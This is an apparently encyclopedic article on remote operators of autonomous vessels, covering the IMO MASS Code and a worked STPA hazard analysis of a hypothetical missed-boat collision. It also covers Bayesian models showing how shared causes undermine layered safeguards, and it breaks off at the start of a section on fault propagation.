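# Remote human intervention in autonomous vessels and how control failures spread

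## Autonomous vessels, their remote operators and the meaning of a control failure

An autonomous vessel is a boat or ship, from a small survey craft to a cargo ship, that can do some or all of its navigation without continuous human control. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for the safety of international shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines this loosely as a ship which, "to a varying degree", can operate independently of human interaction. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) has nobody on board, whether a person steers it remotely, it follows a list of waypoints, or its software determines where it goes. The two terms only partly overlap. A remotely steered launch is a USV with hardly any autonomy, while a cargo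 ship with a full crew can be a MASS if a computer handles collision avoidance.

Designers of autonomous vessels nearly always provide for a remote operator, who monitors the vessel and can take control of it. The operator usually works from a remote operation centre ashore ("shore control centre" or "remote control centre" in older papers), but sometimes from a nearby boat. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, gave several reasons to expect this arrangement to last. Ships are expensive, and owners will want some supervision of them. The law will probably continue to require a captain somewhere. Components fail, and ships meet conditions outside their design limits. Once a centre has an operator on duty, it is also usually cheaper to leave complicated situations to that person than to automate every one of them, so the operator will probably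 be left with the difficult work.

Engineers use the term supervisory control when automation does the continuous work and a person sets goals, monitors and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In Rødseth and Wennersberg's interpretation, the human is effectively in control up to level six, and the automation is in control from level seven.

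One person may oversee several vessels. *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) describes a shore centre that the European research project MUNIN outlined between 2012 and 2015. The centre would oversee about 100 ships from three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor. Each operator would have about six ships on the open ocean and spend ten minutes of every hour checking each one.

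### From sensor to rudder

Radar, cameras, a compass, a satellite positioning receiver and the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio, each provide part of the information an autonomous vessel needs to navigate. In a step called sensor fusion, software combines this information into one list of the objects around the vessel, with a position, course and speed for each. Other sensors measure oil pressure, battery charge or water in the hull.

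Planning software works from that list. It holds the route, compares the vessel's intended track with charted dangers and moving traffic, and changes course or speed when there is a risk of collision, under the same international collision regulations as other ships. The autopilot converts the chosen course into rudder angles, and the engine controls convert the chosen speed into thrust.

A communication link carries data from the vessel to the operator's display and commands back to the vessel. The operator's company writes the procedures, trains the staff and decides how many vessels one person watches. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article from a body that certifies ships against technical rules, treats the ship, the remote operation centre, the link and the people at both ends as parts of one system. It makes sense to study how failures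 spread in the same way, because each part acts on what it receives from the part before it.

Suppose the compass reads three degrees wrong. The fusion software uses the ship's heading to place radar echoes on the chart, so the echo of a ship two nautical miles away appears about 190 metres from its true position. The planning software plots a course around the wrong position, and the autopilot follows that course accurately. The operator's display uses the same combined data and shows the echo in the same wrong place, so the operator, whose job is to catch the error, sees a consistent picture.

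ABS, another certifying body, divides the same work by task instead of by device. Its four tasks are monitoring, analysis, decision and action, and it counts a function as autonomous only when systems perform all four. If the decision or the action depends on a human, the function is semi-autonomous. IMO uses nearly the same four steps to define a "control action", so even gathering information counts as one. Hazard analysts generally use the phrase only for a command that a controller gives, and this narrower sense is more useful for tracing how a bad command or a bad reading moves through a vessel.

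### Degrees of autonomy and changes of mode

IMO introduced four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed how its existing treaties would apply to such ships:

- Degree one: seafarers on board operate and control the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, with seafarers ready to take control.
- Degree two: people at another location control the ship, and seafarers on board are available to take over.
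- Degree three: people at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The degrees have caused a fair amount of confusion. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a note for a marine insurer's clients, Crossley (2026) pointed out that degree one, read in isolation, seems to fit many modern ships, since automated processes and decision support are already standard across the world fleet. Crossley advised that an ordinary crewed ship should declare its degree of autonomy as "Not applicable".

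Rødseth and Wennersberg raised a more fundamental objection, that a scale including the crew's location mixes two separate matters. Moving people ashore, they argued, does not change the ship's autonomy, only how long a person needs to respond. They proposed that autonomy is either present or absent, depending on conditions. In their example, a ship's autopilot is autonomous when the way ahead is clear for long enough that the operator can trust it to sail the ship. Among obstacles, the same autopilot is merely automatic, because somebody has to keep judging whether the course is still safe. It becomes autonomous again if it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts an operator early enough, although the autopilot itself works as before.

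IMO has since moved in this direction with its Code, which does not sort ships by degree of autonomy. The Code is non-mandatory, covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO made the change because, as Shahbakhsh (2026) explained in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, one function on a ship may be autonomous while another is remotely operated and a third still needs people on board. This mixture can change with traffic, weather, connectivity or the condition of the ship's systems.

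Rødseth observed in a 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that a ship in calm weather on the deep sea may be almost fully autonomous, while the same ship in narrow waters and heavy traffic may need a person to control it directly from ashore. A ship could therefore be under remote control as it leaves port, autonomous as it crosses an ocean, and under remote control again as it enters another port. IMO expects the operator's plan for the ship to describe these changes and the criteria for making them. To prevent confusion, its Code also provides that people at two locations should not be able to control the ship at the same time, and that both the ship and the centre should have a clear indication of where control lies.

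When neither normal automation nor a human can control the vessel, it needs a fallback state, a condition that its designers have defined in advance and that should not result in an intolerable risk. Rødseth's examples of last-resort actions are basic, such as dropping anchor or shutting down propulsion. Rødseth and Wennersberg noted that a fallback state is in general not the condition with the least risk. Whether its risk is tolerable depends on where the ship is, since stopping the engines gains time in mid-ocean but makes the ship an obstacle in a busy strait.

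In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) worked from a draft of the Code and saw a contradiction between calling a function autonomous and requiring human oversight of it. The conditional definition removes much of this contradiction, since a function can run without intervention under specified conditions while a person stays ready to take over when those conditions end. But this arrangement depends on the person being ready. The adopted text expects crew and remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. Whether people can do that is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

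### Control loops, and failures in which nothing breaks

A control loop has five elements: a controller, the control action it gives, the process it controls, the feedback it receives about that process, and its model of the process, which it uses to choose the next action. For the autopilot, the controller is the software, the control action is a rudder order, the process is the moving ship, and the feedback is the compass heading. The model consists of the software's estimate of the present heading and a rule for how the hull responds to the rudder.

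This loop sits inside larger ones. The planning software controls the autopilot by giving it courses. The operator controls the planning software by approving, changing or overriding its plans, relying on a display for feedback and on a mental picture of a ship that may be hundreds of miles away. The company controls the operator through instructions and staffing, and gets feedback from reports and logs that may arrive weeks later. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, starts from a diagram of such loops.

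A controller's picture of the process is its vulnerable part, because the controller acts on what it has recorded or believes. Even a sound controller will act wrongly as long as that picture is wrong.

The word "failure" is too narrow to cover everything that can go wrong. IMO defines a failure as the loss of an item's ability to perform its specified function, which fits a snapped cable or a broken pump. "Control inadequacy" is a broader term for any control action or feedback that is missing, wrong, mistimed or wrongly sustained, whether or not a part has broken.

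A correct command can still end in a collision if it comes too late. Suppose a vessel travelling at 12 knots, or about 370 metres a minute, needs 600 metres to turn clear of an anchored barge. If the operator orders the turn 1,000 metres from the barge, the vessel avoids it comfortably. If the operator gives the same order 90 seconds later, the vessel has travelled another 555 metres and hits the barge, even though the direction and rudder angle are correct. An engineer who inspected the vessel afterwards would find no defective part, because the rudder moved as it should and the link delivered every message.

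The other forms of control failure are just as ordinary. An operator who holds a turn too long can swing the vessel into the path of another ship. A camera image frozen on a calm scene gives the operator wrong feedback, and is perhaps worse than a blank screen, which is easier to recognise as a fault. The IMO term "systemic failure" is close to the same idea and includes events that arise from unforeseen interactions among parts of a system.

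A control inadequacy spreads when it passes from one component or person to others that act on its output. The wrong compass reading spread this way through the fusion software, the planning software and the display. At every step in such a chain, a cross-check or an alert person might stop the error.

A shared cause, by contrast, is one fault or condition that disables several safeguards or several vessels at once, such as a power cut at the remote operation centre or a faulty software update sent to a whole fleet. There may then be no sequence to interrupt. Under the version of the Code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), risk assessors should consider foreseeable events that affect more than one system at the same time, as well as single failures. That version also classifies any abnormal condition that concerns more than one ship as an alarm.

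### Who notices, and how much time is left

Control can pass to the operator in two ways. In a handover, the automation detects a problem, raises an alarm and gives the operator control. In a takeover, the operator notices the problem and takes control without being asked. The physical actions that follow may be identical.

Porathe proposed a display for remote operators that opens when the automation detects a deviation, so that an operator called to the desk by an alarm can quickly understand the situation. Porathe conceded that a situation might develop without the system detecting it, in which case the display does not open. The misplaced radar echo is such a case. The automation has no reason to raise an alarm about a picture that looks consistent, so only a takeover can help.

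Takeovers are also the harder demand on human attention. A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the automation is doing and need time to recover that knowledge. Porathe, drawing on earlier research by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, listed three ways this happens: vigilance declines and complacency grows during long monitoring, the person processes information passively instead of using it to steer, and the feedback they receive becomes poorer or changes form.

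Designers disagree about the remedy. MUNIN's hourly check of each ship was meant to keep the operator in the loop. Rødseth and Wennersberg would rather free operators from watching uneventful voyages and have the automation alert them when they are needed, provided it detects the change early enough for a person to understand it and act. Their proposal is sound for handovers, but it offers little protection when the automation's model of the situation is wrong, and an operator who has been doing other work is poorly placed to notice the error.

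Either kind of intervention can work only if the available time is longer than the required time. Available time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. Required time is how long it takes to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, send the command and have the vessel respond.

Rødseth and Wennersberg use a similar pair in their rule for safe autonomy. Their "minimum deadline" is how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. It must exceed the "maximum response time", the longest the operator needs to gain sufficient awareness of the situation. Their example is a crew asleep at night on an ocean passage, with nobody ashore as backup. If the crew needed 20 minutes to respond, the automation would have to predict 20 minutes ahead. For two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots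 each, that means detecting the other ship at eight nautical miles.

Their two terms are similar to available and required time, but not identical. The minimum deadline depends on what the automation can foresee, whereas available time starts at the first detectable sign, even if no person or system detects it. Required time continues after the operator has understood the situation, because it also includes the delay on the link and the slow response of a heavy hull.

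The time available for an operator to intervene and the time the operator needs both vary with the situation. Speed, traffic and nearby land shorten the available time. The operator needs more time when a second vessel is in trouble or when already absorbed in other work. IMO's Code calls for "ample time" for the operator to establish awareness and assume responsibility, but does not give a figure in seconds or minutes.

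### Two questions and the evidence for them

No single method shows both how a control inadequacy spreads through a vessel's software, machinery, displays and organisation, and whether a remote operator can notice and counteract it in time.

Hazard analysis is strongest at tracing the paths a failure could take through a vessel, even one that nobody has built yet, but it does not show how often a failure will follow any of them. Mathematical models add probabilities and durations, though their results are only as good as their inputs. Accident investigations describe sequences of events that happened, often timed to the second. Most concern ships with crews, who could feel a vibration or look out of a window, so applying their lessons to remote operators ashore requires some care. Collisions of uncrewed vessels are more directly relevant, but there are far fewer of them to study.

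The second question needs evidence about people. Simulator experiments can measure how quickly and how well participants take control under conditions the experimenter chooses, but a participant who expects something to go wrong within the hour keeps watch differently from an operator in the fifth month of quiet voyages. Interface studies vary what is on the screen, which helps to separate the operator's limits from those of the display. Experts and working operators can describe situations that nobody has measured, though their experience may come largely from conventional ships. Operations in service involve real staffing, communication links and boredom, but serious trouble is rare, and a long run of uneventful voyages gives little information about how an operator would handle it.

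## Hazard analysis: tracing an unsafe control action through the system

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a vessel could cause harm, ideally done before it enters service. The older methods focus mainly on parts that might fail. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the component failures that could combine to produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each component that might fail and works forward to the consequences. Both work well for a pump or a winch, but they are much less useful when every part does what its designers intended, as with the turn ordered 90 seconds too late.

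### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different approach called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. Accidents happen when a system's controllers fail to enforce certain constraints on its behaviour, such as a minimum distance from other ships. A broken part is only one way a constraint can be violated. The controllers include software, operators, companies and the authorities that regulate those companies.

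*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When a ferry carried these cars with their engines off, the devices worked as designed and disabled them. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

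The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed spacecraft, is closer to the problem of a remote operator with a misleading display. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the loss step by step. The landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air. The computer recorded a landing and switched off the descent engines, which would have been the right command on the ground. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to Leveson and Thomas. Engineers expected the legs to produce false signals, but nobody had put this into the software requirements.

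STAMP is a theory of how accidents happen. STPA is the procedure for applying it to a system before an accident occurs, while CAST applies it to past accidents. A single hypothetical collision is enough to illustrate all four steps of STPA.

### A missed boat in four steps

Suppose a USV is travelling at 12 knots and needs 600 metres to turn clear of an obstacle. A small fibreglass fishing boat is drifting in its path. The boat gives a weak radar echo and does not broadcast its position. The USV's detector, a program that picks out objects in camera images, finds the boat at 1,500 metres and follows it for most of a minute. At 1,200 metres, low sun on the water reduces the contrast in the images, the detector's confidence falls below its threshold, and it stops reporting the boat.

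The tracking software, which lists the objects around the vessel, waits ten seconds for another report and then removes the boat from its list. The collision avoidance software finds nothing ahead and holds course. The remote operator's display uses the same list, so it shows clear water. No alarm sounds, and the operator does not take over. 97 seconds after the detector lost the boat, the vessel passes the last point at which it could turn to avoid a collision. It hits the boat about a minute and a half later.

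The first step is to define the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Here the losses are death or injury aboard the fishing boat and damage to either craft. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here the hazard is that the vessel does not keep a safe distance from other craft.

"The detector misses a boat" is a cause of the hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes this early, because analysts who begin with one suspect component tend to overlook the others. They recommend a short list of hazards, usually no more than seven to ten. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, for example that the vessel must keep a safe distance from other craft. A second constraint applies when the first is violated. If the vessel is getting too close to another craft, something or somebody must detect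 this and act in time. Remote operators are there largely to enforce this second constraint.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the system's control loops arranged one above another, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The diagram shows functions rather than physical connections, so an arrow from the operator to the vessel means only that the operator has some way of sending a command. The command may still be wrong, fail to arrive or have no effect.

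*A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure* (Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues, 2020) includes such a diagram for the navigation system of an autonomous cargo ship, with the parts needed here. One function detects objects, another identifies them, and a third plots them on a map and tracks them. A risk function calculates how close each object will come and when. A collision avoidance function compares the results with set limits and requests a new path if necessary.

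A simplified control structure for the missed boat has the company at the top, followed in order by the operator, the collision avoidance software, the autopilot and the vessel. Feedback runs from the camera through the detector to the tracker, and from there to both the collision avoidance software and the operator's display.

Leveson and Thomas's method for finding missing feedback is to take each controller's responsibilities, ask what information the controller needs to carry them out, and look for the arrow on the diagram that supplies it. The operator is responsible for stepping in when collision avoidance misses an object. To do this, the operator must know about objects that collision avoidance has not detected, but no arrow supplies that information. The analyst can therefore find this flaw from the diagram before considering sun glare or detection thresholds.

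**Step three: find the unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the collision avoidance software's command to change course, they are:

- Not given: the software orders no change of course while the boat lies on the vessel's track.
- Wrongly given: it orders a turn that puts the vessel on a collision course with another ship.
- Mistimed: it orders the right turn when the vessel is already within 600 metres of the boat.
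- Stopped too soon or applied too long: it ends the turn before the vessel is clear, or keeps turning until the vessel is heading for something else.

Each entry needs its context, because holding course is right in empty water. In the example, the software's unsafe control action is of the first type. The operator's is too, because the operator does not take over while the automation steers towards the boat. Such omissions are hard to catch in operation because a vessel that should have turned and did not looks the same as one on an ordinary passage, whereas a wrong turn changes the heading on the display.

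In step four, the analyst looks for scenarios that explain why each unsafe control action might occur and why a safe command might not take effect. For the missed boat, the explanation for the unsafe control action involves five places in the system, each with its own constraint.

| Where | What happens | Constraint broken | Feedback that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Stops reporting the boat in the glare | Keep reporting an object near the track while any sensor can still pick it up | A thermal camera image or raw radar echo from the same patch of water |
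| Tracking software | Deletes the boat after ten seconds | Do not record water as clear merely because reports have stopped | A "lost object" message with the last known position and time |
| Collision avoidance | Finds no risk and holds course | Do not keep course and speed into water that no sensor has confirmed as clear | A map of the areas the sensors cannot currently see well |
| Operator's display | Shows clear water | Distinguish "nothing there" from "nothing reported" | The live camera image beside the processed chart |
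| Remote operator | Leaves the automation in control | Take over when the vessel is heading for an object it is not avoiding | An alarm for the lost object, or any view that bypasses the tracker |

The last two rows depend on the second. One deletion removed the boat from both the software's picture and the operator's, so the two safeguards shared a cause of failure. A bigger screen or a more alert operator would not have helped as long as the tracker supplied everything on the screen. The operator needs at least one source of information that does not pass through the tracker. STPA cannot determine whether a person would notice a small boat in glare on a video feed.

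Adding the missing alarm is harder than it appears from the table. Waves and birds constantly cause false detections, and a tracker that never deleted anything would soon fill the map with objects that do not exist. If every deletion set off an alarm, operators would learn to ignore it. It might work better to sound the alarm only when the tracker deletes an object that it had followed for at least 30 seconds and last placed near the vessel's intended track. The vessel could also slow down until a sensor confirmed that the water was clear, which would give the operator more time.

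The second question is why a safe command might not take effect. Suppose the operator does spot the boat on a camera and orders a turn. The order might arrive late over a congested link. It might also arrive on time and then be undone. If the designers allowed the software to return to the planned route after a manual manoeuvre, it could reverse the turn because its map would still show clear water. The operator and the software would then be giving the autopilot conflicting commands, each reasonable given the information behind it.

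An analyst can also follow the diagram upwards to whoever chose the ten-second rule, perhaps after tests with larger boats. The company relies on logs to learn whether such choices were sound. But when the tracker loses a boat, the vessel will usually still pass it at a safe distance by luck, and the log will contain no alarm, manoeuvre or object. A company that judges its vessels by the number of alarms would count this as a good voyage. To discover the error, it would have to compare the recorded camera images with the tracker's list.

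### Published analyses of autonomous vessels

The early studies had to analyse ships that did not exist. In *Preliminary Results of a System-theoretic Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships' Safety*, Wróbel, Krata and Montewka (2019) analysed a fully autonomous merchant ship. They based its control structure on published descriptions of concept ships and consulted experts from research projects. They listed 23 hazards, from collision and flooding to being refused passage on security grounds, and summarised possible measures against them under people, software and hardware. They also rated how uncertain the knowledge behind each measure was, and found the most uncertainty in the software measures. This matters for the missed boat, because most of its remedies are software changes. Wróbel and colleagues called their results incomplete because they had analysed an idealised ship.

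Chaal and colleagues saw the control structure diagram as the weak point of this early work. The 2019 analysis reused a simplified diagram from an earlier study by Wróbel's group, who had named it as a major limitation. To improve on it, Chaal and colleagues brought together two captains, a chief mate, a deck officer and an engineer officer, and asked what information they needed for each navigation task, where they got it, and what they did with it.

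The answers added two functions missing from the team's previous diagram. One checks whether a new route would run the ship aground, and the other controls the lights that signal some of the ship's actions to other ships. Grounding is a well-known danger, but analysts working from the earlier diagram would have had no grounding check to examine. Chaal and colleagues covered only open-sea navigation and stopped at the diagram, so they gave no count of unsafe control actions.

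Their diagram also has a gap that is relevant to the missed boat. They describe the detection function as sending a warning when it finds a new object, but list no warning for an object it has lost. This may be because they drew the diagram by assuming that software will take over the functions of human officers one by one. An officer who loses sight of a boat in the glare remembers that it was there a moment ago, but probably wouldn't think to list that memory as information the job requires.

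*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025), a study by researchers at two Korean maritime institutes, deals with ships in a degraded state, where one function has exceeded its design limits but the ship as a whole can still operate safely. Using expert workshops, the researchers identified 10 hazards, 31 unsafe control actions (their counts by category add up to 32) and 92 loss scenarios. Navigation accounted for 21 of the scenarios, propulsion for 20, sensors and connectivity for 17 each, human interaction for 10 and cybersecurity for 7.

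They named four main risks: loss of situational awareness, unequal information, delayed commands and poor coordination between systems. Unequal information means that the ship and the remote operation centre work from different pictures. This is dangerous, but someone can discover it by comparing the two pictures. The missed boat is nearly the reverse, because both sides have the same wrong picture. Comparing them reveals no discrepancy and may even reassure the operator.

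Two later analyses concentrate on the operator. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, examined a loop of operator, interface and autonomous control system and listed 16 unsafe control actions. In the first, the operator does not send a necessary command because the interface has not provided timely information, and one listed outcome is a collision with another vessel. This closely resembles the missed-boat example. In another, the operator sees the need to act but the interface does not allow them to override the automation. For late feedback, they recommended real-time updates to the operator. In the missed-boat example, these would only deliver the wrong information sooner, unless some of them bypassed the tracker.

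Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, studied a remotely controlled ship with a small crew on board. With a panel of four academics and a former ship's officer who now works in academia, they identified 27 unsafe control actions and 42 factors that could cause them. Thirteen of the actions involved the human operator and 14 involved the ship's systems. The team argued that STPA is good at finding an unsafe command but poor at explaining the human and organisational reasons for it, so they combined it with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts human error into four levels, from the act itself up to the organisation.

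In Zhang and colleagues' example, an operator orders a collision avoidance manoeuvre too late. They traced the delay to a cluttered display and too much information, then to inadequate simulator training and poor monitoring of the operator's workload, and finally to a company that put throughput ahead of fatigue management and the design of the centre. The chain is plausible but hypothetical. It would also not explain the missed boat, because the display in that case was wrong rather than cluttered.

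It is debatable whether STPA needs this addition. Leveson and Thomas already treat supervisors and companies as controllers whose decisions the analyst should examine. They also group HFACS with the older methods that explain accidents as chains of failures, which STAMP was supposed to improve on. Still, a checklist of human factors could help engineers who might otherwise write "operator error" and move on.

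The totals of 16, 27 and 31 unsafe control actions are of very little use for judging which ship is safer, because the teams counted different things. At least eight of Zhang and colleagues' 27 concern information that a controller receives late, misreads or never gets, which a stricter analyst would list as causes. Hasbullah and Theotokatos included "data inaccuracy" among their hazards, although it too is a cause by the handbook's definition. The Korean study's scenarios for a ship that does not start its backup propulsion describe it drifting into heavy traffic or towards shallow water. Those are consequences, whereas step four is meant to explain why the backup did not start.

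### How far the method can be trusted

The best evidence that STPA finds things other methods miss comes from a fertiliser plant. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a comparison with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a plant looking for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. An experienced HAZOP team analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before the plant opened and produced 436 actions. A missing valve cutoff later contributed to a hydrogen fire there. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analysed the same system, using information available before the plant opened. It found the causes of the fire with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

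HAZOP had also given too little attention to missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers, and common causes that defeat backups. All three appear in the missed-boat example, so the result is encouraging for vessels. But it comes from one incident at one plant, described by the person who devised the theory behind STPA. In 2018 Leveson and Thomas wrote that STPA had been compared with older methods many times and had always found everything the older methods did and more. Leveson is more cautious in her 2026 paper, where she writes that very few of the comparisons are scientific and that the STPA teams in many of them were inexperienced.

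A more serious objection is that the analysis depends on the analysts' diagram. According to the handbook, STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, but the Korean researchers concluded that it is limited in detecting them because it relies on control structures, hazards and losses that the analysts define in advance. Both can be right, because STPA is good at revealing unexpected combinations of things on the diagram, such as two safeguards fed by one tracker, but much less likely to reveal something that nobody thought to draw.

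Defenders of the method have several answers. Leveson and Thomas say that a diagram can start out incomplete because the later steps expose missing controls and feedback, and the analysts then revise it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposed a formal structure for scenarios to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. This should make the results depend less on who does the analysis, though a reviewer who checks the scenarios against a faulty diagram may miss the fault. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues more modestly that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system but can prevent whole classes of them. For example, a display with an independent camera view protects against losing track of a boat, whether the cause is glare, spray or a software fault nobody anticipated.

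Simulation offers an outside check on the analysis. In *Identifying Test Scenarios for Simulated Safety Demonstration using STPA and CAST*, Wallner, Gran and colleagues (2023) carried out a small STPA of a USV that follows an underwater vehicle on a cable and found five unsafe control actions, all involving the command to accelerate. They proposed simulating both the dangerous scenarios that the analysis identifies and a sample of those it suggests are safe. An accident in the supposedly safe group would show that the analysts had missed something. This seems the most convincing of the answers because it does not rely on analysts finding their own omissions, although a simulator without sun glare would not reveal the missed boat either.

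Software that adjusts itself makes the diagram harder to draw. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, argued that analysts should examine the part of a system that makes the adjustments as well as the part it adjusts. If a vessel raised its own detection threshold in rough seas to reduce false alarms, the program that raised it would be another controller, and raising it while a small boat is near would be another unsafe control action.

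STPA also gives no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a gap to fill with data and simulation. Wróbel and colleagues left out risk figures on purpose because they considered them misleading or unnecessary, and Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, not by the probability of failure. The argument is that software fails by doing what its developers intended in a situation they did not foresee, and that this, unlike random wear, has no failure rate. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected one case of venting in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

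The argument is strong for an error in the requirements but weaker for a detector, because engineers can count how often a detector loses small boats in test footage, by distance, light and sea state. A designer with a limited budget needs such numbers to decide what to fix first. Estimating the probability of the missed boat is a task for mathematical models. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, which works only if the analysts have linked each hazard to the right losses. Hasbullah and Theotokatos linked "data inaccuracy" to loss of the mission but not to loss of life, so a designer who used their table to address the deadliest hazards first would have left the missed boat until near the end.

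The lack of timing is at least as serious for a remote operator. "Too late" is a standard entry in step three, but the method does not define how late that is. In one of the handbook's own examples, an aircraft must begin to slow down within "TBD seconds" of landing, and someone else has to supply the figure. The 97 seconds in the missed-boat example likewise came from an assumed speed and distance. If the detector had lost the boat at 700 metres instead of 1,200, the operator would have had only 16 seconds, but the diagram, the unsafe control actions and the broken constraints would have been the same.

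## Mathematical models: how faults spread and how much time a supervisor has

Mathematical models estimate how likely each step of a failure is and how long it takes, which a control structure diagram does not show. Researchers have mostly built separate models for the two. Models of how faults spread represent the vessel as a network of parts that can pass faults to one another, and often don't include a human. Models of supervision represent an operator with limited time and leave out most of the vessel. The probability that the operator fails to act in time connects the two kinds of model.

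### Dependence and the missed boat

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node represents something that may or may not be true, such as "the detector has lost the boat", and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Each node also has a table. If the node has no causes in the diagram, the table gives the probability that it is true. Otherwise the table gives a separate probability for every combination of its causes. The probability of any complete sequence of events is the product of the matching entries:

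P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

The upright bar means "given".

Much of the diagram can come directly from a hazard analysis. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA*, a study of software risk on autonomous ships, makes the losses from STPA the final node and the hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios successive layers of causes behind it. It adds results from a failure modes and effects analysis at the matching level. The analyst then has to fill in the tables, which is usually harder.

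Take the missed boat, which vanished from the operator's display when the tracker deleted it, and suppose that the designers have since added a cross-check against a second sensor. Four numbers are enough for a small network. They are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements:

- The detector loses a small boat in one encounter in 100 (0.01).
- The cross-check fails to restore the boat in one such case in five (0.2).
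- The vessel needs to manoeuvre to avoid the boat in half of all encounters (0.5).
- The operator misses the boat one time in ten (0.1).

If each number holds regardless of how the other steps turn out, the probability is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0001, so the vessel fails to avoid a boat in one of every 10,000 encounters.

But the operator's figure of 0.1 applies only if the boat is on the screen. If the display uses the faulty tracker, the operator can find the boat only in some other way, such as in an unprocessed camera image, and might miss it eight times out of ten. The product then rises to 0.0008, even though the detector, the cross-check and the operator's diligence are unchanged. A vessel that met 20 small boats a day would have one such event about every two months, instead of one in about 500 days.

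The operator has a 0.1 probability of missing a boat in general, but a 0.8 probability of missing one that the tracker has already deleted. Two events are independent if knowing about one does not change the probability of the other, so these two failures are not independent. Even with good data, an analyst could easily treat them as independent by measuring how often operators overlook boats on ordinary watches and entering the result in the table.

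Adding safeguards does not help much if they share the same weakness. A second operator who missed one boat in ten, independently of everything else, would cut the original risk to one in 100,000. A second operator looking at the faulty display would at best cut the risk from 8 to 6.4 in 10,000 (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Even if each person had a separate chance of noticing the boat, it would take 11 people at that display to do as well as one person with an independent view. But whatever hid the boat from the first person would probably hide it from the rest. Each extra safeguard multiplies the risk by the probability that it fails when the others have already failed. When the failures share a cause, that probability can be close to one, so the extra safeguard barely reduces the risk.

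Partial dependence also raises the risk considerably. Suppose the designers improve the display so that only one tracker error in ten removes the boat from the screen. The operator's probability of missing the boat is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and the risk of collision is 1.7 in 10,000. Analysts can also use a Bayesian network to infer the likely cause of an effect. If the operator has missed the boat, the probability that the display was not showing it is 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%. A display fault that accompanies only a tenth of the tracker errors would therefore contribute to nearly half of the collisions.

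### Faults that cross between software and hardware

*Failure dependence and cascading failures* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two terms that engineers often mix up. Failure dependence is a lasting relationship in which the failure of one component can damage another or make it fail. A cascading failure is the chain of events that may result. Failure dependence can exist in a system for years without causing a cascading failure. Zhao and colleagues found little research on dependence itself, which they attributed to the large amount of data and complex analysis it requires.

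Reliability models traditionally assume that components fail independently. In *A Stochastic Approach for Evaluating the Reliability of a MASS*, Corsi, Jakovlev and colleagues (2026) compared crewed and uncrewed versions of a search and rescue patrol vessel using block diagrams, which combine the reliabilities of separate components. With moderate uncertainty about how long components last, the uncrewed version was at least as likely as the crewed one to complete its missions. They drew each component's average lifetime from a probability distribution instead of fixing it, which accounts for uncertain data but not for dependence between failures. They acknowledged that classic block diagrams can overestimate reliability when failures spread or have a common cause.

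In *Reliability Modeling of Fault Propagation in Software-Hardware Coupled Intelligent Ship Systems*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined two kinds of model to try to measure how much error the assumption of independence introduces.

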